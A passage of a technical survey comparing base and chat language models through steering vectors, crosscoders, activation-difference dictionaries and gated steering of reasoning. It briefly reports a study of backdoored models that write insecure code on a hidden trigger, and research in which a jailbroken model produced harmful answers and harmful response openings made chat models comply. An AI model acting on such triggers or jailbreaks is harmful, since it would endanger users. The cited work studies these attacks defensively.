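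They trained 32 such vectors in Qwen-1.8B-Base on a single arithmetic prompt. It contained one solved problem, showing only the final answer, followed by a new one: if a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7, what is a × b? Seven of the 32 vectors made the model work through the problem in steps. One of the seven raised accuracy on the same kind of problem with other numbers from 11% to 63%.

The training used no correct answers, so it could hardly have taught the model arithmetic. The base model must already have been able to solve many of these problems step by step, and the vector made it do so. This is stronger evidence of an existing ability than Eriskii's experiment provides, though for a much narrower behavior.

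The measured gain may overstate the effect of steering. The solved example had primed the unsteered model to answer directly, so its 11% score understates what it could do with a better prompt. The scoring also accepted a completion if one of a few set phrases containing the right product appeared anywhere in the text, which gave longer completions more chances to pass. On the training problem, the steered model first guessed 80, copying the answer from the solved example, and then worked its way to 99.

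Mack and Turner also doubted that applying one direction at every position could activate every hidden behavior. They suggested that some behaviors might need a vector that depends on the activations, and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to provide one. The adapters generalized less well than their vectors. One adapter made the model answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese, with mistakes that varied with the numbers.

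### Replacing a much larger adapter

Eriskii's result led another LessWrong user to try using trained vectors to make an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it. The original version used an adapter with about 175 million parameters. The follow-up replaced the adapter with two vectors for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Each vector has 4,096 entries, for a total of 294,912 parameters, or about one six-hundredth as many.

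The vectors did nearly as well as the adapter on a test of finding a secret word, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. They did clearly worse on questions about the attributes of fictional people. An adapter multiplies the activations by a matrix, so the change it makes depends on the input, and the second test may require more of that flexibility. Since Qwen3-8B is already a chat model and the training used about a million examples, the follow-up gives stronger evidence that fixed vectors can be powerful than it does that base models contain an assistant.

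### What the base model had already seen

Like the base models that refused harmful requests, Qwen3-4B-Base may have been pretrained on a lot of assistant text. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* thought this could also explain much of why modern base models follow instructions so well. Eriskii's project began with a similar idea, that modern base models might have learned enough about AI assistants to imitate one when steered.

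If the base model's pretraining data included a lot of text about chat assistants such as ChatGPT, the vectors may be selecting a character the model had already learned, including how it speaks and takes turns. The result would still show that a fixed shift in activations can bring out that character, but not that ordinary human writing is enough to create it. Training the same vectors in a base model whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, such as LLaMA 1, would help determine whether it is.

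## Adding chat-specific features to base activations in Gemma 2 2B

Trained vectors can make a base model act like an assistant without resembling the change that chat training made, so they are weak evidence about that change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied the change directly in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They broke the activations of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B into thousands of features, then added the chat-specific features to the base model's activations. This removed more than half of the divergence from the chat model's predictions. But the chat model contributed a lot to the result, because its activations helped determine which features to add and its layers did the second half of the processing.

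### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of two models at once. It has a dictionary of features, each meant to stand for one concept, and it approximates the activations at any token as a sum of the few features active there. From both models' activations together, it computes a single strength $f_j(x) \geq 0$ for each feature $j$. It then uses these strengths to reconstruct each model's activation separately:

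$$\tilde{h}_{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}} \qquad \tilde{h}_{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature has one direction in the base model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$, and another in the chat model, $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. The vectors $b$ are constant. Training optimizes for accurate reconstructions and few active features. Minder and colleagues trained theirs on web text and chat conversations at layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers. It has 73,728 features, of which about 100 are active at a typical token.

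Each feature has a single strength shared by both models but a separate direction for each, so the relative lengths of the two directions show which model uses it. The researchers call a feature chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and shared if the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer one. They found 62,373 shared features, 134 chat-only and 5 base-only. Most of the rest fall between shared and chat-only.

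These counts may overstate how similar the two models are. A crosscoder can only use a limited number of active features, so training favors features that lower the error in both models. For example, it favors a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model.

### Features wrongly labeled as chat-only

Earlier crosscoders used a different training loss and found far more chat-only features, most of them spurious. That loss included a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, on each feature's strength times the combined length of its directions:

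$$f_j(x)\left(|d_j^{\text{base}}| + |d_j^{\text{chat}}|\right)$$

If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, this penalty can shrink the base direction to zero, making the feature look chat-only. The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. For a shared feature with strength 2 and two directions of length 1, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. If the crosscoder instead learns a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with strength 2 and length 1, the total penalty is still 2 + 2 = 4.

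With the old loss, Minder and colleagues got 3,176 chat-only features for the same two models. They checked how well each feature's chat direction explained the base model's activations, compared with the chat model's. By this test, 67% of these features were substantially present in the base model too. The newer loss, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their size, so splitting a feature uses two of the limited places instead of one. By the same test, only 1 of its 134 chat-only features was substantially present in the base model.

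The old crosscoder had 109 pairs of split features, each with a base-only and a chat-only feature whose directions were nearly the same. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. So the two models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts, a difference that a fixed shift can't reproduce.

### What the chat-only features respond to

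Many of the 134 features correspond to decisions an assistant has to make. Some activate when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, asks for a summary, or asks about the model's own feelings. One responds to the length of answer the user wants.

Several of the features concern refusal, which fits the later finding that chat models have more than one refusal direction. One feature is strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" and inactive on "Why are men so evil?", while another shows the opposite pattern and seems to respond to stereotypes. The researchers steered the chat model with each of them and asked how to make cheese. With the first, the model cited safety precautions and said it couldn't provide instructions, and with the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it went on to talk about making cheese.

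Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that chat training made active in new situations. Some of the 134 chat-only features may therefore represent concepts the model learned in pretraining.

### The causal test

To find out whether the features matter for behavior, the researchers built hybrid activations. They ran both models on the same text, took the base model's activation at layer 13, and added the chat model's version of a chosen set of features $S$, each at its strength for that token:

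$$h_S(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

When $S$ contained every feature, they also subtracted the base model's reconstruction so that shared features weren't counted twice. They then passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the unmodified chat model's.

The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. The researchers averaged the divergence over full responses and, separately, over tokens 2 to 10 of each response. They left out the first token so that a later comparison with template tokens would be fair to the other methods.

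Swapping in all the features cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the nine early tokens, compared with unchanged base activations. Crosscoders trained with the old and new losses did almost equally well, so training with the old loss led to mislabeled features but lost little information about the difference between the models.

The researchers then took the 3,176 most chat-leaning features of the new crosscoder, matching the number from the old one. The more chat-specific half cut the early divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. So about 2% of the dictionary provides a large part of the reduction that all the features achieve at the start of a response. Only 134 features are chat-only in the strict sense, so most of these 1,588 are not.

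### Template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only features activate mostly on chat template tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore tried a simpler intervention without any features. They used the chat model's full activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else.

Restoring the template tokens left a divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens, which is as good as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features. Adding that half removed 50% of the early divergence, so the early divergence must have started at about 1 or a little more. The researchers report that the starting divergence was over three times as high in the early tokens as over full responses, so restoring the template tokens probably removed no more than about a third of the divergence over full responses.

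The restored activations can affect the whole answer through attention, and a template token just before the answer is a convenient place to keep a summary of the request. (For the first token of a response, the model predicts directly from the last template token. The hybrid would have been almost perfect there, which is why the researchers left that token out.)

Steering experiments on base models often use no template, or a plain layout such as "Q: … A:". If much of the difference between the two models occurs at the template tokens, the choice of which tokens to steer could matter as much as the choice of vector. But the template result isn't evidence for a fixed shift, because the chat model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches these tokens, and its activations there differ from one conversation to the next.

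### The first tokens of a response

Early tokens diverge more in Minder and colleagues' results because base and chat models differ most at the start of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues had already found this pattern in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then measured the divergence between each base model and its chat version at every token of those answers. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones.

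The opening of a response also strongly affects the rest of it. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Chat models, which otherwise almost never produced harmful content, did so more than half of the time when given the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

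This helps explain how a simple vector can have such large effects on a base model. The vector may only need to change the first few words, after which the base model continues in the same style. But the opening has to suit the request, or the model will refuse harmless requests too, as it can when steered with the refusal direction.

The concentration is also easy to overstate, because the opening is only a small part of most responses. If the divergence averages 1 unit per token over a 300-token response and 3 units per token over nine early tokens, those nine contribute 27 of the 300 units, or 9%. Qi and colleagues measured responses to harmful requests, where the first words largely settle whether the model refuses. For a long explanation or a piece of code, a method that gets only the opening right could leave most of the difference in place.

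### How much the chat model contributes

Everything after layer 13 belongs to the chat model, so the experiment doesn't steer a base model. Even with no features added, the starting point is half chat model. The 59% is therefore a share of the gap between this hybrid and the chat model, and the gap between the base model and the chat model may be quite different. Good results also don't show that the base model's later layers would respond to the same features.

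Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report a more encouraging result in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They gradually replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with the chat model's layers, apparently starting from the bottom. With half of the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions, though it kept the base model's directness. Early in the process, it named ChatGPT and OpenAI when asked who had trained it. It correctly identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

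If the researchers did start replacing layers from the bottom, the base model's later layers received the chat model's activations. This is the limiting case of steering at a middle layer, with an exact correction at every token. These later layers can apparently turn such activations into something like an assistant, but one with the wrong name. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the early layers represent being a chatbot and the later ones turn this into being ChatGPT, because the base model's pretraining data included text about ChatGPT. They describe the outcome informally, without scores, so it's hard to know how good the half-replaced model was.

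The strength of each feature, $f_j(x)$, also depends on the chat model, because a crosscoder computes it from both models' activations. The correction at each token therefore contains information about what the chat model is doing there, which might include whether it has detected a harmful request. A useful steering method would have to estimate these strengths from the base model's activations alone, and Minder and colleagues didn't test whether that is possible.

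Both models also processed responses that the chat model had already written, so the hybrid only had to predict the next token of a good response and never had to continue from its own mistakes. In free generation, a wrong word early on could cause more errors later in the answer.

### What the crosscoder misses

A crosscoder never reconstructs activations perfectly. Write $\varepsilon$ for the error, meaning the real activation minus the reconstruction. The difference between the two models then splits exactly into a part the features capture and a part they miss:

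$$h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}} = \big(\tilde{h}_{\text{chat}} - \tilde{h}_{\text{base}}\big) + \big(\varepsilon_{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Swapping in all the features adds the first bracket to the base activation. Minder and colleagues also tried adding only the second bracket, which cut the divergence slightly more than the features did over full responses. The features did better over the early tokens, by more than a factor of two.

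The two cuts add up to more than 100% because, for small differences, divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the base activation is 2 units away from the chat activation, the divergence is proportional to 4. Moving the base activation 1 unit closer reduces that to 1, so either half of the shift on its own removes 75% of the divergence.

The features describe the opening of a response fairly well, but over the whole response, what they miss matters at least as much as what they capture. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a complete list of the features that chat training changed. The change could be spread over so many directions that it has no short description.

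But the large error could also come from the method. The crosscoder learns to reproduce the complete activations of both models, which have most of their content in common. It explains about 88% of the variance, but if the difference between the models is small compared with the activations, the unexplained 12% could easily include much of that difference.

### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

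Dumas and colleagues tested this by training a dictionary directly on the difference $h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}$, again at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Such a dictionary doesn't need features for what the models share. When they repeated the causal test, adding its features removed 88% of the divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's features. Adding only the error removed 30%. Much of the crosscoder's error therefore contained structure that a better-suited dictionary could find.

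The new dictionary explained only 82% of the variance in the difference but removed a larger share of the divergence. Dumas and colleagues see this as a hint that some of the change in activations has no effect on behavior. If so, an average difference could steer better or worse than we would expect from the share of the variance it explains, depending on which part of the change it captures.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) provides some support for this approach in a different setting. In models fine-tuned to write code with a security flaw when given a hidden trigger, dictionaries trained on activation differences isolated the responsible features much better than crosscoders did. However, a planted backdoor is a far narrower change than chat training.

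Dumas and colleagues mention a concurrent project that used a dictionary of this kind to steer the base model, with the base model's own later layers processing the changed activations. In one example, the chat model's next word in the middle of a refusal was "you", while the base model strongly favored a quotation mark. Adding a single direction gave "you" a probability of 0.9 in the base model and halved the divergence between the two models at that token. The example covers only one token of one conversation, and the researchers found the direction by searching for one that would bring the two models' predictions closer at that token.

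### Is the change low-dimensional?

These dictionaries use many directions, so their success doesn't show that a few are enough. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so 2,304 independent directions can produce any vector in it. The crosscoder has 32 times that many features, and even the 1,588 that halved the early divergence could span more than two thirds of those dimensions.

Dumas and colleagues also trained a smaller difference dictionary with 2,304 features, which still removed 82% of the divergence. About 100 features were active at each token, and the active set changed from token to token. This description is sparse because each token uses only a small part of the dictionary. Low dimensionality is a much stronger condition, since it would require the same few directions at every token.

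The experiments therefore support the weakest of the three claims, that an input-dependent correction can bring a base model's activations close to a chat model's. The same setup could test the stronger claims with little extra work. To test whether a fixed shift is enough, researchers could add only the average difference at every token and measure the remaining divergence. The full swap already includes one constant vector, $b_{\text{chat}} - b_{\text{base}}$, but Minder and colleagues don't report its effect separately. To test whether a few directions are enough, researchers could keep only the part of each difference that lies along the same 5, 10 or 50 directions. If ten directions removed most of the divergence, the remaining problem would be how to set ten numbers at each token without running the chat model.

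## Switching vectors on token by token to recover reasoning

The crosscoder experiments needed thousands of features and the chat model's activations to bring a base model's predictions close to a chat model's. Gated steering uses far fewer vectors. Venhoff and colleagues applied it to reasoning, with 5 to 15 vectors that a thinking model switches on and off while the base model writes. In the version for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, they recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was trained largely on another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. The results suggest that base models have many of the necessary skills, but it is harder to establish that reinforcement learning mainly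 teaches when to use them, because the thinking model keeps supplying information throughout the answer.

### Why reasoning is a sharper test

Mathematics problems have right answers, so researchers can grade responses without judging how much they resemble an assistant's, and a friendly tone doesn't affect the score. A thinking model may also score 50 points higher than its base model, a gap large enough to measure partial success.

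Switching vectors also suits reasoning. A solution may require restating the problem, then calculating, then checking a result, and one fixed vector would push toward the same mixture of these at every token. An earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), found separate directions for several such behaviors inside thinking models. Adding a direction made its behavior more common, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The paper left open whether such directions would also work in a base model.

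The reasons to expect success differ between the two training methods. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model learns from text it wrote itself, so training can only reinforce steps it already takes at least occasionally. In distillation, the model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger thinking model. Those solutions may contain steps the base model would almost never take.

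### Building the hybrid model

Venhoff and colleagues first sort the sentences of a thinking model's reasoning into categories. They average the activations over each sentence and train a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, as a crosscoder does, but for a single model. They keep the dictionary very small so that each feature acts as a category. The version they published in October 2025 used 430,122 sentences from answers to 12,102 exam questions. A language model then named the categories. For a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B there were 15, including "Planning Next Steps", "Verifying Intermediate Steps" and "Expressing Uncertainty".

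The researchers train a new steering vector in the base model for each category, because a direction that distinguishes kinds of sentences may not cause a model to write them. They keep the model's weights frozen and train each vector to make the thinking model's sentences in that category more probable, given the preceding text. In the October version, they took the 8,192 sentences that best represented each category and trained on the 2,048 to which the base model assigned the lowest probability. They also trained a "bias vector" on random stretches of reasoning to capture what thinking models do in general.

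During generation, both models read the text written so far. As a formula, the 2026 version's gating rule, described earlier, is

$$h'_t = h_t + g_t\,\alpha_t\,v_{c_t}$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 where the two models predict different next tokens and 0 elsewhere, $c_t$ is the category the thinking model selects, and $\alpha_t$ is the strength the small network sets. The base model's remaining layers then produce the next token, so every token of the answer comes from the base model.

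### Nine pairs of models

The 2026 version tests nine pairs of base and thinking models. Venhoff and colleagues report that four of the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning, four by distillation, and one, the Qwen team's QwQ-32B, by a mixture.

The 11% quoted for distillation includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%, and adding QwQ-32B raises the average to 10.7%, which implies a recovery of about 20% for QwQ-32B (5 × 10.7 − 4 × 8.5 = 19.5). In another abstract of the paper, Venhoff and colleagues count five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones, which puts QwQ-32B in the reinforcement learning group. Recovery is still much higher for reinforcement learning than for distillation under this grouping, at roughly 65% against 8.5%, compared with 76% against 11% under the original one.

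The averages count every pair equally, although the gap between the base and reasoning models was under 10 points for the pair that recovered 107% of it and over 65 points for Llama-3.1-8B. If reinforcement learning tends to leave models closer to their bases than distillation does, some of the contrast between the two groups comes from dividing gains by a smaller gap. This probably doesn't explain all of the contrast, since steering made Llama-3.1-8B worse, and dividing by a large gap can't make a gain negative.

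### The October 2025 results

The original headline was quite different. In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported recovering up to 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of tokens, and they drew their conclusion about thinking models in general. The 91% came from QwQ-32B, the same model whose recovery is about 20% in the later averages. These were the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

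| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

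The last two rows give the best comparison because both use the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Steering recovered 91% of the gap to QwQ-32B and 57% of the gap to the distilled model. But the base model's score differs by four points between these rows, even though the model and the problems are the same. With the higher base score, recovery for the distilled model would be about 50%.

On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the order reversed. Steering recovered 82% of the gap to the distilled model and 58% of the gap to QwQ-32B. The gaps were very small, though. The distilled model solved only 11 more of the 500 problems than the base model, and the steered model solved 9 more. For the smallest pair, the thinking model scored lower than its base model, and the steered model matched that lower score. The paper lists this as 0% recovery, though the formula would give 100%.

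The distilled pairs averaged about 35% on MATH500 in October, compared with 8.5% for the distilled pairs in 2026. Both the test problems and the steering rule changed. In October, the thinking model chose the category and was also used to select among candidate tokens. The program tried several steering strengths, and for the smaller models also several ranges of earlier tokens to steer, then kept the resulting token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. With 10 strengths and 5 ranges, that allowed up to 50 attempts at a single token.

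Widening the search raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on MATH500 from 69.4% to 75.4%. Some of the gain may come from gentler steering, since the program often chose the lowest strength, but some probably comes from letting the thinking model pick the token. For the 32B models, the search covered only six strengths and no choice of range, so it can't have helped them as much. Still, replacing the search with a network that sets the strength could be one reason QwQ-32B's recovery fell so far.

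Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, tried to repeat the October experiment on the smallest pair. Steering lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.4% to 59.4%, compared with a drop from 83.8% to 80.8% in the original. He extracted answers with a script and suspected that the original study had used a language model to grade them, so formatting could explain part of the difference. The original method had also not worked for this pair on GSM8K, so the attempt is weak evidence about the cases where it did.

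### How much the choice of vector matters

The October version includes three ablations, which are tests that disable or scramble one part of a method. All three use Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B on MATH500. The first uses the bias vector alone, the second uses it with categories chosen at random, and the third uses it with random directions in place of the trained ones.

| Steering | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
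|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Random choice of category | 77.8% | 63% |
| Random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| Full method | 84.4% | 91% |

The bias vector alone, the part of the method closest to a fixed shift, recovers 58% of the gap, even though one might expect a fixed shift to fail here. The unsteered base model tended to write bare numbered steps, sometimes going straight to a formula, whereas with the bias vector it restated the problem, explained its choices and checked intermediate results. Venhoff and colleagues describe this as a change of style, but restating a problem and checking results can also make the answer more accurate.

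The category vectors and their timing add about seven points on top of this. The three scrambled versions score within one point of each other, and each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so they don't differ reliably. The gap between them and the full method is less likely to be due to chance. Trained vectors help when applied at the right moments, and applying them at the wrong moments or using arbitrary vectors doesn't produce the same gain. However, these ablations cover only the pair with the best result, which includes QwQ-32B, the model whose recovery later fell to about 20%.

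The vectors the program selected also vary between models. For QwQ-32B on MATH500, it selected fairly evenly among the vectors for stating equations, presenting conclusions, calculating and planning. For Qwen2.5-14B, 61% of the steered tokens used the "Problem Restatement" vector, 36% used "Metacognitive Markers" and only 4% used the vector for numerical computation. Steering still recovered 60% of that model's gap, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from getting the base model to set out a problem properly.

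### Steering a small share of tokens

In October, steering affected between 6.5% and 21.5% of the tokens in an average problem, depending on the models and the test. Venhoff and colleagues take this small share as evidence that a light intervention is enough, but most tokens in a solution are easy to predict, such as the one that follows "the area of the tri".

Suppose both models always choose their most probable token, and a program replaces the base model's token with the thinking model's wherever the two differ. The result is exactly the thinking model's answer, so recovery is 100%, even though the program might have changed only a tenth of the tokens. A low share of changed tokens therefore mainly shows that the models usually agree. The hybrid is interesting because, where the models disagree, the base model receives only a vector, not the token.

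The researchers argue that 15 vectors can't carry enough information to produce good answers to hundreds of different problems, so the base model must be doing the reasoning. But the program chooses a vector at every steered token, and each choice can convey up to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits. With about 98 steered tokens per problem, as for QwQ-32B on MATH500, the choices can convey up to about 380 bits, far more than the 10 needed to specify a whole number below 1,000.

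The base model couldn't decode an arbitrary message from these choices, so the real amount is surely much smaller. But it doesn't have to be large, because when a base model gives two next steps similar probabilities, steering it toward the right one may be enough to solve the whole problem. In the 2026 version, the gate itself also provides information, because steering begins exactly where the thinking model would have written something else.

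### Does reinforcement learning only teach when?

If the base model writes 17 × 6 = 112, the thinking model, which has calculated 102, would write "Wait" next, while the base model would carry on. Their predictions differ, so the program adds the vector for verifying a step, and the base model checks its multiplication and corrects it. On the researchers' account, the base model could already check its work, and the thinking model determined when it should. But determining when to check depended on detecting errors, which is a large part of being good at mathematics.

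Even if steering recovered 100% of the reasoning gap, reinforcement learning could still have taught the model something substantial. The division into mechanisms and timing is reasonable, but it counts anything the thinking model computes to choose a vector as timing. A gate that used only the base model's activations would be a much better test. Heyman and Vandeputte's learned rule for format constraints similarly uses only the steered model's own activations. If a rule that simple recovered most of the reasoning gap, learning when to use each mechanism would really be a small thing. Rank-1 adapters, which make very small changes to the weights, also don't need a second model.

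The claim about distillation has a different weakness. Although successful steering is evidence that the base model has a skill, failed steering is poor evidence that it lacks one, because the vectors might be bad. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in October, when they suggested that smaller models gained less because their steering directions were less clean. The base model could also have a skill that requires coordinated changes at several layers, which one vector at one layer couldn't produce.

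In the 2026 version, Venhoff and colleagues support the contrast with two findings they call independent. One is the difference in recovery. The other is that vectors trained in the base model reach a far lower loss when the categories come from a model trained purely by reinforcement learning. But the hybrid uses those same vectors, and steering works badly with vectors that fit badly, so the difference in recovery is partly a consequence of the difference in loss.

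The final loss is also ambiguous. A model trained by reinforcement learning started out writing like its base model and may still do so, which makes its sentences easy for the base model to predict even without a vector. Distilled models instead imitate the prose of a different model. A lower final loss could therefore reflect familiar wording as much as familiar skills. The reduction in loss from each vector would be more informative than the final value.

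The contrast between 76% and 11% is still interesting, because it is large and agrees with what one would expect from the training methods. It is stronger evidence that vectors can reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning than that distillation installs new skills.

### A backtracking direction that the base model doesn't act on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Backtracking means giving up on a line of reasoning and trying another, often after a word such as "Wait". The distilled model does this regularly, and the researchers wanted to know whether the behavior had some basis in the base model.

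The researchers had the distilled model answer 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked. They then ran both models on these answers. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from shortly before backtracking began and subtracted the average over the full answers. Activations from 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking worked best. These tokens were usually near the start of the preceding sentence, before the model had written anything like "Wait".

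Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more, about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength the researchers tried.

The vector taken from the base model doesn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but", so it isn't just a push toward those words. It also did far better than several controls, including random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. Noise did make the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, and Ward and colleagues don't explain why. They suggest that the direction represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently.

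As with harmful requests, a base model might represent that a step looks doubtful because this helps it predict the text. On most web pages, writers don't start again after a doubtful step, so training on them does little to connect the two in the base model. Fine-tuning can make that connection without changing the direction.

With invented numbers, let $c$ be the component along this direction. Suppose the log-odds that the next sentence begins with "Wait" are $-7 + 0.2c$ in the base model and $-4 + c$ in the distilled one:

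| Model | "Wait" when c = 0 | "Wait" when c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Distilled | 1.8% | 50% |

Both models have the same direction, and steering increases the activation along it by the same amount, but only the distilled model's later layers respond strongly to it. No reasonable amount of this vector would make the base model backtrack, though a different vector might, perhaps at a later layer.

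In the refusal experiments, by contrast, base models refused when steered with a chat model's refusal direction. With backtracking, the base model seems to have the signal but not to respond to it by backtracking. Inducing a behavior in a tuned model with a direction from its base model is therefore not enough to show that pretraining taught the behavior.

One reason for caution is that Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", words the distilled model tends to use. A base model that backtracked by writing "Actually, let me redo this" would therefore have scored zero. The direction is also active in much of the distilled model's text where no backtracking occurs, and sometimes inactive where it does. The researchers think it is one of several signals that together trigger the behavior.

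They describe their result as evidence that fine-tuning repurposes old representations instead of learning the whole mechanism from scratch. This is compatible with the claim by Venhoff and colleagues that distillation installs new mechanisms, because a new circuit can act on an old representation. This model pair is also the one for which gated steering recovered nothing in 2026, as one would expect if its base model lacks several such connections.

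### What this suggests for chat models

Developers usually train chat models by both methods. They start with supervised fine-tuning, which resembles distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples, and then train on preferences or rewards. If the pattern from reasoning models carries over to chat models, steering should recover more of what the second stage taught than of what the first did. The result for QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the comparison trained by both methods, is discouraging because its implied recovery of about 20% is much closer to the average for the distilled models than to the average for the others.

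This is an extrapolation from mathematics, and some of the chat results don't fit it well. Eriskii's vectors were trained on supervised fine-tuning data, yet they gave a base model much of an assistant's behavior in simple conversations. Du and colleagues steered several models with a base model's refusal direction, and the one that had received only supervised fine-tuning responded most strongly.

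The content of the training examples may matter more than the training method. A base model can already write a short, polite answer to a question about France. Several pages of reasoning in which the writer repeatedly doubts a result and starts again are much rarer on the web, at least in text from before thinking models existed. Imitating the short answer may need little more than a shift in activations, while imitating the long reasoning may require new connections between activations. Applying gated steering to one chat model's checkpoints from before and after each stage of training would separate the effects of method and examples better than comparing models from different developers.

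## What steering adds beyond prompting, and what a successful reproduction proves

Steering is one of several ways to get assistant behavior from a base model with little compute. A few example dialogues in the prompt, some hand-written rules or a tiny change to the weights can produce much of the same behavior. Steering is only interesting as a method if it beats these alternatives. Their success also affects what we can conclude from a steering vector that works.

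### Example dialogues in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, put the same 1,011-token text, called URIAL, before every request. It describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gives three questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 graded responses to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded responses to 200 harmful requests for safety. These are the average scores out of 5:

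| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

URIAL recovers about 91% of the gap for Llama-2-7B and about 105% for Llama-2-70B. It also makes the smaller model safer without making it refuse everything. The model's safety score rises from 1.57 to 4.29, while its helpfulness score on ordinary requests rises from 3.05 to 4.22. A prompt has an advantage over a constant vector here because attention lets the model use the examples differently for each request.

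*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later reported less favorable results for URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. Llama-3-8B scored 5.75 with URIAL, compared with 7.86 for its chat version. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, compared with 8.99 for GPT-4 itself, and most of that gap came from the second turn (5.04 against 9.03). URIAL's examples have only one turn each. Extending them to two raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the chat version's 7.73.

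They also found that much of URIAL's apparent success came from how Lin and colleagues sampled text. URIAL's code always picks the most probable token and penalizes repetition. With those settings and no examples, base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn. Adding URIAL's examples raised the score to 6.99, only about 30% of the way to the chat version's 8.06.

Steering results need the same scrutiny, but none of the steering experiments described so far compares a trained assistant vector with a prompt like URIAL on the same base model. Such a prompt could also help with base models that can't handle a chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given the template, so the researchers used plain prompts. On introspective questions, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's responses and under 9%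 of the base model's, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison would be cleaner if the base model were given a few examples.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, made a base model follow instructions by adjusting its token scores with three rules:

- raise the score of the end token steadily as the response gets longer;
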